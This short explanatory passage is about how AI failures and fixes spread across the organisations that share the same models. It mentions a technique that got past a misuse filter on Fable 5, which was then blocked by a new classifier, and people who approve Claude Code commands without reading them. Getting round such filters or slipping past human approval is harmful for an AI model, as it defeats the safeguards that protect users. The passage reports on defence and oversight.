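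AI models make technical failures more likely to recur across organisations, because many organisations use the same few models. A technique that gets past a model's misuse filter will probably work wherever that filter is used. A fix can spread just as widely. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, it could protect every user of the public model without asking any of them to change their behaviour. No comparable fix exists for the habit of approving requests without reading them, which led most testers of Claude Code to accept a dangerous command. Anthropic responded by asking people to approve fewer requests.
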